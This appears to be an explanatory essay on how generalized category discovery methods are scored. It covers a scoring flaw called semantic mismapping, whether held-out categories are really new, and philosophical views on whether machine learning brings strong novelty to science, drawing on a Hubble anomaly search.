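If a program puts 50 pictures in group 7, someone has to decide which category group 7 represents before counting mistakes. Researchers normally use test pictures that people have already labelled. They hide the labels from the program and afterwards match each group to one category in whichever way gives the highest score:

$$\text{Acc} = \max_{A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,A(g_i) = y_i\,\right]$$

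Here $g_i$ is the group the program assigned to picture $i$, $y_i$ is the hidden label, and $A$ is a one-to-one matching of groups with categories. The sum counts the correct answers. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every possible one.

This is fair if the groups have no meaning of their own, as in pure clustering. But the known outputs of a program like SimGCD get their meaning from labelled pictures. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the matching can override this meaning and hide errors. In one of the paper's examples, the program confused a known category with a new one as follows.

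| Program's output | Pictures of the known category | Pictures of the new category |
|---|---|---|
| Output trained to mean the known category | 7 | 46 |
| Output available for the new category | 44 | 5 |

The program got only 12 of these 102 pictures right. Swapping the meanings of its two outputs makes the other 90 answers seem right, so the usual scoring procedure swaps them. Wang and colleagues call this semantic mismapping. For example, a program trained to recognise cats could call most foxes "cat" and most cats "new animal", and still be credited with discovering foxes.

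To prevent this, they keep the meanings of the known outputs fixed and match only the new outputs to new categories. A known animal in a new group, or a new animal in a known group, always counts as an error.

The change had no effect on the scores for CIFAR-10 or for a 100-category version of ImageNet, because programs separated those categories well enough that swapping meanings would have lost more correct answers than it gained. On Herbarium 19, a collection of plant specimens with many similar species, the share of pictures from new categories that one version of SimGCD was scored as classifying correctly fell from 38.3% to 12.6%. The program that had ranked first of seven on new categories dropped to fourth, and the sixth rose to first. Some of the apparent progress in discovering categories in difficult pictures therefore came from the scoring procedure.

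### Are the new categories really new?

One objection to these tests is that none of their categories are new. In one standard test, which uses photographs of 200 kinds of bird, researchers give the program labels for 100 kinds and call the other 100 "new", though people named those birds long ago. For Herbarium 19, they give it labels for 341 of the 683 categories and withhold the rest.

Hiding known labels is a reasonable way to test whether a program can recover distinctions that people have already found useful. Without labels, nobody could measure its errors. But the test also penalises the program for finding a good distinction that the labels don't include. If the program separated males from females in a species where they look different, one of the two groups would count as a mistake.

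The "new" categories may also have appeared in the networks' training data, as can happen in tests of out-of-distribution detectors. Some of the programs that Wang and colleagues tested use features from CLIP, whose training captions may well have included many of the birds' names.

A high score on held-back categories is therefore only indirect evidence that a method could discover a category no one knows about. A more direct test would be to have the method group pictures that experts can't classify, such as those of the 43 unexplained Hubble objects, and then check the groups against evidence the method had not used. If the objects in one group had similar spectra that differed from those of known kinds, astronomers would have a reason to treat the group as a category.

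### A new object, a new category or a new theory?

Philosophers disagree about how much novelty machine learning can bring to science. Ratti argued in 2020 that it can only extend existing theory in molecular biology, because people use existing concepts to label the training examples and interpret the results. Boge raised a related worry in 2022 that deep learning can lead to discoveries without giving people the understanding they need to form new concepts.

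Champion replies in *Strong Novelty Regained* that using old concepts to build a system doesn't prevent the system from changing those concepts. Knowing how to identify something is different from understanding it, and labels may involve very little theory, as when physicists label events only "background" or "anomaly". Scientists can also alternate between identifying examples and refining the category. O'Ryan and Gómez did something like this when they widened their category of "anomaly" during their search, although the kinds they added were already familiar to astronomers.

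Champion also argues that a change in concepts is only one form of strong novelty, and describes four others:

- **Surprise** changes what experts expect to be useful. A computer search for quantum optics experiments found a way to produce a ten-dimensional entangled state with two crystals, when the researchers had thought that nine dimensions was the limit.
- **Blindness reduction** makes people less uncertain about whether an idea is worth pursuing. A network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theory, which suggested that the theory could be much improved.
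- **Eliminating deep ignorance** makes people aware of something true that they had never considered. One study used a network to find that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed.
- **Learning independently of local theory** means finding patterns without relying on the theory that defines or explains the thing under study. One team grouped galaxies into ten classes using 49 measured properties, without assuming in advance how to divide them.

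The Hubble search fits the third of these best. If a smudge is a gravitational lens that nobody had noticed, finding it eliminates a small piece of deep ignorance. But Champion's definition requires the claim to be true, so a candidate that turns out to be a spiral arm doesn't count. Each new object has a modest effect by itself, though a large set of lenses would help astronomers study how matter is distributed in galaxies.

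The results were also somewhat surprising. A program that began with three disks proved useful for finding other things, and Gómez called the result great for data "where you might expect many to have already been found". The results changed expectations about the program and the archive more than ideas about galaxies.

The search did not produce a new category. Astronomers already knew about mergers, lenses, jellyfish galaxies and even the rare rings formed by collisions. The 43 unclassified objects do not make up a new category either, because nobody has shown that any of them belong together. O'Ryan and Gómez think many could be jellyfish galaxies, except that they are not in the dense clusters where such galaxies normally form. Measuring their distances and the motion of their gas would test this. If some are losing gas as jellyfish galaxies do, but far from any cluster, astronomers would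 need to explain what is stripping it away, and the search might then also contribute to theory.
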